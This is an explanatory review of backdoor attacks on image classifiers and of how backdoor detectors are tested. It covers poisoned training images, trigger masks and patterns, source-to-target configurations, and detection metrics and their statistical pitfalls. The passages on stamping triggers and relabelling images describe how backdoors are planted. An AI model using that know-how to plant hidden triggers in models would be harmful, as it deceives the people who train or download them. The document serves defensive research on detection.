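# How robust backdoor detection in image classifiers is to changes in trigger and target configuration

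## Backdoored image classifiers and the ways a trigger and its targets can vary

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or different kinds of road sign. A backdoored classifier sorts ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular mark, called the trigger, it outputs a class that an attacker chose in advance. The behaviour that the trigger activates is called the backdoor, or in many papers a Trojan. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the danger to people who pay someone else to train a network or who download one already trained. These users can test the network's accuracy on their own images, but the test won't reveal the backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger.

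Researchers have since built many backdoor detectors, and developed a lot of them against one simple attack, in which a small square in a fixed corner makes the classifier assign any image that contains it to a single class. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to this setup, and how well a detector works on other setups depends on what the attacker changes and what the defender has access to.

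### Planting a backdoor with poisoned images

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues tested their detector on a backdoored network that sorted 32×32-pixel photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. To create the backdoor, they chose one class at random as the target, stamped a white 4×4-pixel square into the bottom right corner of some training images, and relabelled those images as the target class. They then trained the network in the usual way on the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Across this and three other tasks, they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data, adjusting the proportion so that the trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

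Training looks for the network weights that minimise a sum of errors:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), t)

The first sum is over the clean images x with their true labels y, and the second is over the poisoned images x′ with the target class t. L measures how far the network's output f is from the label. The poisoned images show signs of every kind and have only the white square in common. A network that outputs t whenever the square is present brings the second sum close to zero. This barely increases the first sum, because the clean images don't contain the square.

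The traffic-sign network assigned 97.4% of the test images with the square to the target class, a figure called the attack success rate. Its clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free images it classified correctly, was 96.5%. Wang and colleagues trained another network in the same way but without poisoned data, and its clean accuracy was 96.8%, a 0.3-point difference too small to notice.

Gu and colleagues added stamped copies of images to the training set, while Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, replaced clean images with stamped ones and poisoned only 0.5% to 2% of the data because they considered larger shares unrealistic. Some attackers manipulate the images but leave the labels unchanged, so that a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call these clean-label attacks.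 Researchers also calculate the attack success rate in two ways, either including or excluding images that already belonged to the target class. If they include those images, a trigger that has no effect still scores about 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

### What an attacker can change about the trigger

Wang and colleagues describe a patch trigger with one formula, which applies to every pixel of the image:

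x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original colour value and x′ is the value after stamping. The pattern p contains the trigger's colours, and the mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the picture. In the traffic-sign example, p is white, and m is 1 at the sixteen pixels of the square and 0 at the other 1,008. A smaller m makes the trigger see-through. For example, if a pixel has the value 100 and the pattern is white (255), m = 0.2 brightens the pixel slightly, to 0.8·100 + 0.2·255 = 131.

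The usual settings of a patch trigger are all properties of m and p. Location is where the nonzero entries of m are, size is how many there are, form is how they are arranged, opacity is how large they are, and colour is p. Researchers have varied each of these widely. Gu and colleagues used a trigger as small as a single bright pixel. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square to 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image, and also tried triangles, checkerboards and squares of random colours. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a photograph with a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over it, for which m is small but nonzero across a large area.

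Some triggers don't fit the formula because no fixed m and p can produce them. For example, a warp moves pixels, and a sepia filter mixes the colour channels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, used whole-image colour filters as triggers, partly because many detectors look for a compact patch. Some attackers use a generator that draws a different pattern for every image. Real objects can also be triggers, and an attacker may require more than one. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) includes the case of a network that responds to a hat and a bow tie together but not to either alone.

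Changing the configuration can also make the attack fail. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored networks, varying the size, position and colour of a square trigger as well as the share of poisoned images. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images mostly failed because those corners are already black. In one setting, a network's attack success rate rose from 40% to over 90% when the square's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's side. No position was best on every dataset. The study retrained only the last layers of pretrained networks, which makes a backdoor harder to plant, so attacks on networks trained from scratch probably depend less on the configuration. Still, if a detector misses a network with an unusual trigger, the attack success rate is worth checking first, because there may have been hardly any backdoor to find.

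### Which classes the trigger affects

The target configuration says which source classes go to which target classes. Four arrangements come up again and again:

- In an all-to-one backdoor, the trigger sends images of every other class to one target. The white square on the traffic signs works this way, with 42 source classes.
- In a one-to-one backdoor, the trigger works on a single source class and sends it to a single target. On images of any other class it does nothing.
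- In an all-to-all backdoor, one trigger sends each class to a target of its own. Usually class c goes to class c + 1 and the last class wraps round to the first, which *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) expresses as (c + 1) mod K for K classes.
- An attacker can also plant several triggers with a target each, say a red square for one class and a blue square for another.

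With K classes, the attacker can pick any number of source classes from 1 (one-to-one) to K − 1 (all-to-one). Many papers call a backdoor with only some source classes "partial"; *UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors with arbitrary sources and targets, calls it "X-to-one". Backdoors can also be untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong prediction.

An all-to-all backdoor and a set of triggers with one target each both produce many target classes, but their structures differ. According to *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), an all-to-all backdoor consists of K one-to-one backdoors that share one trigger. Several triggers with one target each amount to several all-to-one backdoors in one network, so each target class has a patch that causes images from all other classes to be classified as that target, whereas no class in an all-to-all network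 has such a patch.

Despite its name, the "single target attack" that Gu and colleagues ran on handwritten digits is one-to-one, not all-to-one, because it relabels stamped images of one digit as one other digit. Across all 90 combinations of digits, the network failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images. Their all-to-all attack failed on 0.56%, with no loss of clean accuracy. More elaborate targets weakened the attack very little, at least on easy images.

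To make a backdoor depend on the source class, TrojAI's testers also stamped the trigger on images of other classes during poisoning and left those labels correct. Without such examples, the network could learn to assign any image with the trigger to the target class. The testers put up to four triggers into one network, and some networks assigned images from the same source class to one of two targets, depending on which trigger the image carried.

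Gao and colleagues observed in 2020 that most attacks and defences dealt with triggers that work on every source class, and relatively few studies looked at several triggers.

### Three kinds of variation

Claims that a detector copes with "different triggers" can rest on quite different experiments.

Many researchers build a large number of networks and give each its own fixed trigger. Abad and colleagues did this, and so did TrojAI for most of its networks. TrojAI's testers produced 19,264 networks for image, text and other tasks, about half of them backdoored. A collection like this tests whether a detector can handle whatever trigger the attacker picked, but the trigger doesn't vary within any one network.

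A single network can also respond to many versions of a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network on white squares in nine positions (four corners, four edges and the centre), all with the same target, and each square worked more than 90% of the time. *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (2022) deals with a harder case, in which there are several target classes and the attacker can place triggers anywhere. An attacker can also restrict when a trigger works. TrojAI's testers built networks in which a polygon worked only in one part of the image, or only when it was red.

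The trigger can also differ between the training images and the test images. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a 3×3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels on the test images, attack success fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack, while brightening them made no difference. Mirroring every test image before classification cut attack success on one network from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%.

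This result shows that a backdoor can be sensitive to changes in its trigger, but not whether a detector would miss a different network whose trigger sits in a different corner. An attacker can also easily reduce this sensitivity. Li and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned images during training, and the resulting backdoor responded to many versions of its trigger. A physical trigger needs some of this tolerance because distance and camera angle vary. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

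### What the defender holds

In the most common scenario, the defender has only a finished network and a few correctly labelled clean images. The main family of detectors for this scenario uses trigger inversion. For each class, an optimisation searches for a small mask and pattern that push many clean images into that class, and a class that needs an unusually small mask is the suspected target. Neural Cleanse is the best-known example. Some related methods, such as MMBD, need no clean images. MMBD searches for inputs on which one class's score exceeds all the others by a wide margin (*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, 2025). Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, though it requires heavy computation. It can wrongly flag clean networks, because some have natural backdoors, which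 are small changes that alter the predicted class of many images although nobody planted them. According to *UMD*, most of these methods also assume an all-to-one backdoor.

A defender with a collection of example networks, some clean and some backdoored, can train a second classifier to tell the two apart. If this classifier uses only statistics of the weights, it is fast. TrojAI supplied its participants with such collections. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis did best on smaller networks and got much worse on large ones. The classifier may miss a backdoor whose configuration is missing from the collection, and arbitrary source and target classes allow far too many configurations to include them all.

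A defender who has the training set can instead try to find the poisoned images before they do harm. These methods look for images that differ from the rest of their class in their internal representation in a network or in how well the picture matches its label. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) considers images scraped from the web, where an attacker may have hidden several triggers across different classes. These methods cannot help someone who has downloaded a trained network but not its training data.

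Finally, the defender may test inputs as they arrive by altering each image and checking whether the effect on the prediction is suspicious. The method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) divides the image into regions, paints over candidate regions one at a time and flags a region if the predicted class changes. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works even when the network runs on someone else's server. However, detectors of this kind cannot reveal a backdoor until an attacker uses the trigger.

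### The datasets

Four datasets appear in much of this research, and they differ enormously in their number of classes.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Image size in pixels | Possible source–target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey | 10 | 28×28 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32×32 | 90 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32×32 | 1,806 |
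| YouTube Face | faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 | 55×47 | 1,644,806 |

The last column matters when searching for one-to-one backdoors. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours to search all possible targets. At the same speed, searching all pairs would take about nine months. The number of classes also affects how unusual a target class looks compared with the others. Three targets make up almost a third of the classes in MNIST, but only about 0.2% of those in YouTube Face.

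## How detection performance is measured

A backdoor detector can determine up to four things: whether a network is backdoored, which classes are the attacker's targets, what the trigger looks like, and which images contain it. Each task has its own metrics, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another. For instance, it may correctly flag a network as backdoored but identify the wrong target class.

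### Is the network backdoored?

Researchers test a detector on a collection of networks, some backdoored and some clean. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored networks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean networks that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all networks that it classifies correctly. If a collection has 50 networks of each kind and the detector flags 45 backdoored and 5 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90%, its false positive rate is 10% and its accuracy is 90%.

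Most detectors produce a score, so these figures depend on the threshold the user sets. The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked backdoored network scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a user who has to accept or reject a network still needs a threshold, and the AUC doesn't provide one. If the clean networks score between 0.80 and 0.85 and the backdoored ones between 0.90 and 0.95, the AUC is 1, but a user who flags scores above 0.5 will flag every clean network.

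Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently. Suppose detector A ranks 80% of the backdoored networks above every clean one and ranks the rest randomly among the clean ones. Detector B ranks all the backdoored networks above 90% of the clean ones but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.90. Detector A can catch 80% of the backdoored networks without any false alarms, while detector B has to flag 10% of the clean networks before it catches any.

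Cross-entropy is stricter about the scores themselves. The detector gives a probability q that the network is backdoored, and the penalty is −log q if it is and −log(1 − q) if it isn't. The score is the average penalty over all networks, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and TrojAI's early pass mark was half of that. A detector that is right less often can get a better score. One that is always right but only 60% confident scores 0.51, whereas one that is always 90% confident and wrong about every tenth network scores 0.33. Confident mistakes add a large penalty, which is infinite if q = 1 for a clean network. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually made AUC its main metric, but when its testers later picked detectors for closer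 analysis, they required good values for both AUC and cross-entropy.

### Which classes are the targets?

Here the detector judges individual classes rather than whole networks. Precision is the share of flagged classes that are targets, recall is the share of targets that the detector flags, and F1 combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). If three of ten classes are targets and the detector flags four classes, two of them correctly, its precision is 0.50, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.57.

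Accuracy is a poor measure of detection because most classes usually aren't targets. With one target among 43 classes, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.98. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) tested Neural Cleanse on traffic signs with a trigger of stripes across the whole image. Its accuracy over classes was 0.95, but it found only 10% of the poisoned classes. The paper recommends looking at the true positive rate, or recall, but a detector that flags every class gets a perfect score on that measure. On MNIST digits with stripes, GangSweep, which generates candidate triggers with a neural network, found 78% of the poisoned classes, but its accuracy was only 0.53.

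The target configuration also changes what these numbers mean. In an all-to-all network, every class is a target, so every flagged class is correct and precision is always 1. For a one-to-one backdoor, a detector must identify the source class as well as the target. If it is scored on source–target pairs, a detector that flags nothing on a classifier with 43 traffic-sign classes misses the backdoor but is still right about 1,805 of the 1,806 pairs.

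Many trigger-inversion detectors flag a network as backdoored if any class looks unusual, as measured by the anomaly index. If the inverted triggers have a median size of 60 pixels and the scaled median absolute deviation is 10, a class with a 25-pixel trigger has an index of 3.5. According to *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, a class with an index above 2 typically has over a 95% probability of being an anomaly. That figure applies to one class at a time. If the trigger sizes in a clean network followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. If the classes were also independent, at least one would do so in about 21% of clean networks with 10 classes and 63% of those with 43. Real trigger sizes won't follow the curve exactly, but a threshold that is safe for 10 classes can be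 far too loose for more.

*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combined the verdicts on whether a network has a backdoor and which class it targets into four grades. The table shows how they apply to a traffic-sign network with a backdoor targeting class 33 and to a clean network.

| Classes flagged | Grade if the target is class 33 | Grade if the network is clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Failure | Fully correct |
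| 33 | Fully correct | Failure |
| 33 and 7 | Right target plus a false one | Failure |
| 7 | Wrong target only | Failure |

An ordinary true positive rate counts the last three rows of the middle column as equal successes, since the detector raised an alarm each time. Guo and colleagues consider a verdict useful only if it includes the right target. An analyst who trusts a verdict with the wrong target could repair the wrong class and then use the network with its backdoor intact. However, the grades combine missed backdoors with false alarms on clean networks, so readers still need a separate rate for each.

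### What does the trigger look like?

Guo and colleagues also measured how well the recovered mask M matches the true mask Mₜ:

precision = ‖M ⊙ Mₜ‖₁ / ‖M‖₁

recall = ‖M ⊙ Mₜ‖₁ / ‖Mₜ‖₁

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the masks pixel by pixel, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the entries. If all entries are 0 or 1, the sum is a pixel count. For example, suppose the true trigger has 8×8 = 64 pixels and the recovered mask has 40, of which 32 lie inside the trigger. Precision is 32/40 = 0.80 because most of the recovered mask lies inside the trigger, and recall is 32/64 = 0.50 because the mask covers only half of the trigger. F1 is 0.62.

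Pang and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared pixels by the number of pixels in either mask. In the same example it is 32/72 = 0.44, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. The difference grows when a mask contains many faint pixels. Suppose a detector recovers the 64 pixels perfectly but also assigns a value of 0.01 to the other 960 pixels of the image. Its precision by the first formula is still 0.87, but its Jaccard similarity is only 0.06 because that measure counts every nonzero pixel in full.

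These measures don't account for colour, and they require a single true mask for comparison. A backdoor triggered by a square anywhere in the image has no such mask, and neither does one triggered by a warp. A recovered trigger can also have no overlap with the true one and still cause the model to assign images to the target class. *Isolate Trigger* therefore also reports how often images with the recovered trigger are misclassified.

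Researchers disagree about how closely a reconstructed trigger needs to match the real one. A common view is that a rough match is good enough for repair, because when the target class is known, retraining even with randomly generated images can bring the attack success rate below 30%. *Isolate Trigger* argues for closer matches, because across six combinations of dataset and attack, closer reconstructions tended to go with better repairs. But the attack success rate after repair was below 3% in all six, which left little room for improvement.

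### Which images carry the trigger?

For detectors that check single images, the false acceptance rate is the share of images with the trigger that pass as clean, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. Low rates can still mean many errors. If 1% of 50,000 training images are poisoned and both error rates are 5%, the detector misses 25 of the 500 poisoned images and throws away 2,475 clean ones. Researchers can find out whether 25 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor only by training a network on the images that remain.

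Some recent methods use conformal calibration to limit one of the two errors in advance. *RPP* (2026) limits false rejections. The defender scores n clean images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share α of them would be flagged. The probability of flagging a new clean image is then at most α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6% for α = 0.05 and n = 99. This bound holds only if new clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, and it does not limit how many poisoned images the detector will miss. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, instead limits false acceptances, using a reference set of samples that are probably poisoned. It calls a missed poisoned sample a "type-I error", but other papers often use that term for a false alarm, so a guarantee on "type-I error" can refer to either error.

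### Ten models are not many

Robustness claims often rest on very few networks. Pang and colleagues trained 10 backdoored models for each attack and setting. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 288 models in total, but only 18 for each combination of attack type, dataset and architecture.

When a detector finds 10 out of 10 backdoors, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate extends down to about 69%. A detector that finds only 69% of such backdoors would still detect all ten 2.5% of the time. The lower bound rises to 83% with 20 out of 20 and to 95% with 72 out of 72.

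Comparing trigger configurations is even harder. Suppose a detector finds 10 of 10 backdoors with a small square trigger and 8 of 10 with a large one. A difference at least this large would arise by chance almost half the time if the detector were equally good on both, so it is weak evidence that the larger trigger hinders detection. With ten networks per configuration, the count has to fall from ten to five before the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test. Experiments this small can reveal a large drop in performance, but they can't show that a detector is equally good on two configurations.

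Evaluations usually include fewer clean networks than backdoored ones. In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues used 20 backdoored networks and one clean network for each of two datasets. A correct verdict on a single clean network gives almost no information about a detector's false positive rate.

### Most alarms may be false

A collection like TrojAI's, in which half the models are backdoored, is convenient for testing but probably unlike the models that people download. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models. If it is 1%, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models in a set of 10,000, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. About 15% of its 585 alarms would be correct. In a collection that is half backdoored, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

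If 1% of networks are backdoored, the false positive rate must be at most about 0.9% for at least half of the alarms to be correct. Showing that a detector meets this limit requires testing it on roughly 400 clean networks with no false alarms, far more networks than most papers include.

*Isolate Trigger* reasonably objects that missing a backdoored class is much worse than suspecting a clean one. This is true if an alarm only leads to a second, quick check. But if each alarm leads the defender to discard or retrain the network, and 85% of alarms are false, the defender will soon start to ignore the detector.

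### What a fair robustness test reports

A second study, *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad et al., 2025), surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, most of the attacks used simple visible patches, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Most of the papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

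A robustness test should give results for each configuration separately. A detector that catches all 90 networks with a corner-square trigger and misses all 10 with a colour-filter trigger has a true positive rate of 90%, which mostly reflects how many corner squares the testers included. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found this problem in text classifiers, where good overall benchmark scores concealed large differences between datasets and kinds of trigger. Detection also depended on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Testers who change the trigger should therefore keep the training the same, so they can tell whether the trigger or the training made the detector fail.

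The test also needs clean networks with the same architecture, and preferably with the same variety of training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, shows why varied settings matter. Its detector at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, it flagged none of the six, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 46%.

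Testers should fix the threshold before they see the results. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) chooses the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on a pool of models that excludes the one under test. This keeps the tested model from influencing the threshold, but it gives both rates equal weight, which is a poor choice when backdoors are rare. It also requires example models, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a defender who already has a clean model for the task could just use that one. To avoid needing an existing clean model, the defender in *CBD* (2023) trains several "shadow" models on a few clean images and calibrates the threshold on their scores. The shadow models need only resemble a clean network in the statistic that the detector measures, so they can be too inaccurate for practical use.

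Testers who compare several detectors should set all the thresholds by the same rule. Otherwise, a detector can appear more robust only because its threshold is looser. *IDEA* (2026), which studies backdoors in agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies one conformal rule with the same target false positive rate to every method, including older image detectors such as STRIP and SCALE-UP that originally had no such limit on false positives.

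Researchers should also report the attack success rate of every backdoored network. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on ten poisoned models and got low detection rates for two attacks on MNIST, but those attacks had mostly failed. The object-detection study avoids this problem by keeping only models that scored above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on images with the trigger. But this filter also removes backdoors that work only half the time, which are still dangerous and may be harder to find. Reporting the success rate next to each detection result lets readers tell failed attacks from missed backdoors without having to exclude any models.

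## How exactly a backdoored network recognises its trigger

During training, a backdoored network only has to tell images with the trigger from images without it, so it doesn't need to learn the whole trigger. If the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner, the network could rely on a bright patch in roughly that place, or on a single sharp edge. The feature it learns determines which altered versions of the trigger still work. That feature also limits what a detector can find, because a detector that has only the network can recover the learned feature but not necessarily the attacker's original square.

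### Changing the trigger after training

A simple way to find out what a network has learned is to alter the trigger on the test images until the attack stops working. The attack by Li and colleagues mostly failed once they moved their small square by a few pixels, so the network had learned the trigger's position as well as its pattern. Darkening the pixels weakened the attack more than brightening them did, so the network hadn't memorised the exact shade of grey. It may instead respond to any contrast above a certain level at that position.

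The sensitivity to location comes from the training data. In a shorter follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) shrank each test image by a few pixels and randomly padded it back to its original size. Attack success on one network fell to 22.7% with two pixels of shrinking and to 1.6% with four. When they trained another network on poisoned images that had been randomly mirrored and shrunk, attack success stayed at 100% under the same changes. They also photographed a few printed images from near and far. The second network assigned all of them to the target class and the first did not, though a few photographs are weak evidence.

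Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, studied changes in strength more systematically, with seven attacks and four datasets. They trained each network on a trigger of one opacity or size and tested it with others. Networks trained on a weak trigger usually responded to stronger versions too, but networks trained on a strong trigger often failed to respond to weaker ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a square with an opacity of 0.3 classified at least 98.7% of triggered images as the target class at every opacity from 0.3 to 1. A network trained on a fully opaque square did so for 46% of images at an opacity of 0.5 and only 10%, which is chance, at 0.3. The activations of the neurons most involved in the backdoor moved further from their values on clean images as the trigger became more opaque.

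Enlarging a trigger can weaken it. On photographs of faces, a network trained on a white ring 8 pixels wide had an attack success rate of 98.7%, but enlarging the ring to 12 pixels cut this to 33%, close to this dataset's baseline of about 28% for a trigger with no effect. A fan-shaped flower still worked 99.5% of the time when enlarged from 8 to 14 pixels. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of overlap with the original trigger. An enlarged ring covers different pixels, so changing its size also changes its location.

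### A direction inside the network

Just before its final layer, a classifier has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. The final layer then gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, averaged the features of clean images (μ_clean) and of the same images with the trigger (μ_trig), and computed the direction from one average to the other:

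d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

If the network recognises its trigger by this shift, shifting the features directly should activate the backdoor even in an image without the trigger. The researchers tested this with 100 CIFAR-10 images on a network whose trigger was a small white square. Without any shift, the average probability of the target class was about 7%. It rose to about 90% at six tenths of the shift the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

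One backdoor can have many triggers partly because the network reduces each image to a smaller set of features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32·32·3 = 3,072 numbers, which the network reduces to 512 features. The pixels of an image containing the trigger can therefore be changed slightly in at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent ways while all its features stay approximately the same. Each of these changes turns the planted trigger into a different-looking one that the network can barely distinguish from the original.

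Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, give a condition under which an altered trigger must still work. Take the average features of images with the planted trigger, and suppose that the target class leads the runner-up there by a score of γ. Suppose also that moving the features by a distance r changes each score by at most L·r. The target's score can then fall by L·r while a rival's rises by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L·r. The target class still wins if

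r < γ / (2L)

With γ = 6 and L = 1, any change to the picture that brings its features within a distance of 3 of that average activates the backdoor, whatever the change looks like. Triggers that land further away may still work, so the condition can't be used to identify which ones will fail. The paper also doesn't estimate L for a whole network, which makes the formula more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting it.

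The experiments tested networks on triggers absent from their training data. On CIFAR-10, the planted trigger worked on 99.5% of images, and unseen triggers with similar internal features worked on 97.1%. Random variations from the same limited set of patterns worked on 75.0%, and patterns from outside that set worked on 10.1%, the rate expected by chance. Feng and colleagues conclude that similarity of features matters more than similarity of pixels. However, variations spread evenly over the limited set worked on 91.4%, and the paper reports no check of their features, so belonging to the set may account for much of the effect.

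Unseen triggers worked at least 90% of the time on average in all 75 combinations of dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. But the researchers had designed the planted trigger to generalise, and most of the other attacks they tried lost more of their success when the trigger changed. *Lilith* therefore shows how far a backdoor can generalise, and most backdoors probably generalise less.

### What a detector needs to find

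A backdoor responds to more than its planted trigger. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, described the planted trigger as a single point that training generalises into a distribution of valid triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found several working triggers for a backdoored network without access to the planted one or the training data. They optimised changes to images to fool a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then chose colours or cropped pieces from the results as triggers. They argue that no backdoor is really secret, because anyone with access to the network can exploit it.

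Abad and colleagues (2026) also claim that alternative triggers survive the repair of a network. They searched for small pixel changes that raise the target's score and also move the features along d. Across 24 backdoored networks, these changes worked on 63% to 100% of images. A repair method called BAN cut the success rate of a planted white square from 97.3% to 11.7%, but changes found by a new search on the repaired network still worked on 80.9% of images. After another method, NAD, the square worked on 8.9% of images and the newly found changes on 63.4%. The researchers conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, because a defender can look for any change that activates the backdoor and doesn't need the original trigger.

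I put less weight on these success rates than the researchers do, because the search produced a separate change for each image. Tiny changes tailored to one image can usually make a clean network output a chosen class too. In the same study, an ordinary search that ignored d succeeded on 98.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the white-square network, without changing any colour value by more than 8 out of 255. The researchers didn't run either search on clean networks, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the backdoor. They also needed the planted trigger, which a defender wouldn't have, to compute d.

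A useful detector has to find a single change that sends many images to the target class and has no equivalent in clean networks. A detector that finds one can correctly flag the network and name the target class without recovering the planted trigger. Trigger inversion, for example, often returns a pattern smaller than the planted one, so a poor match between the two patterns is not evidence that the detector missed the backdoor.

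### Training on a different trigger

When testers train a new network for each configuration, the strength of the backdoor varies along with the trigger. In their 2023 study, Abad and colleagues measured this with square triggers on four pretrained architectures and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The side of the square was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side. The squares were black, white or green and sat in one of the four corners or in the middle, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 2%. The researchers trained five networks for each combination. (Their total of 11,120 networks seems to count green squares on MNIST, which they left out because its images are grey. Without those, the total is 9,920.)

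Trigger size affected attack success more than the poisoning rate did. With white squares in one corner of MNIST images, AlexNet's attack success stayed around 10% at the two smaller sizes but reached up to 80% at the largest. The comparison is reasonably fair because both factors varied fourfold (doubling the side of a square quadruples its area).

In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two smaller sizes of trigger square mostly failed in the middle of the image, where the digit or object is, and did better in the corners. In TinyImageNet, squares in the middle worked, while those in the corners mostly had a success rate near 0%, although large green ones reached up to 40%. The effect of colour is harder to isolate. The study attributes a rise in GoogLeNet's attack success on CIFAR-10 from 10% to almost 90% in one setting to the use of white, but the black square was at the top right and the white one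 at the bottom left. Position probably wasn't the cause, since the corners otherwise gave similar results.

These networks also had to recognise the trigger mostly with existing features, because the researchers kept most of the pretrained layers fixed. The backdoor almost never worked when they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, but it began to work when they retrained more layers. A network trained from scratch can learn a feature for a tiny mark, which is presumably why a single bright pixel worked as a trigger in the original BadNets experiments.

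### When a weak attack looks like a weak detector

Differences in attack strength can distort a comparison of detection results. Lin and colleagues ran two trigger-inversion detectors, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, on networks trained on square triggers of different opacity. Neural Cleanse usually flags a network when the anomaly index exceeds 2, and FeatureRE when its score is below −0.75. The table shows part of their results, with the attack success rate measured on the trigger as planted.

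| Trigger opacity | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse anomaly index | Size of recovered mask | FeatureRE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 593 | −0.89 |
| 0.3 | 11.8% | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 593 | −0.89 |
| 0.4 | 67.7% | 25.1 ± 5.7 | 405 | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 70.1 ± 59.3 | 261 | −0.80 |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 39.6 ± 21.5 | 241 | −0.53 |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 29.8 ± 16.5 | 341 | −0.57 |

The second column shows that the attack had hardly worked at opacities of 0.2 and 0.3, so there was little or no backdoor for Neural Cleanse to find. These rows therefore don't show that it has trouble with faint triggers. Lin and colleagues count them as successes for the detector because the recovered triggers changed the prediction on practically all images. I don't find this convincing, because the recovered masks cover more than half of the image, and a change that large could easily do the same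 to a clean network.

FeatureRE flags a network as backdoored when its score is below a threshold. Its average scores are below that threshold for the two networks whose faint triggers barely worked, so counting every poisoned network as backdoored would credit FeatureRE with finding those triggers. At opacities of 0.7 and 1.0, its average scores are above the threshold, even though the attack succeeded over 99% of the time. These missed detections are real failures because the attacks were at least as strong as the one at an opacity of 0.5.

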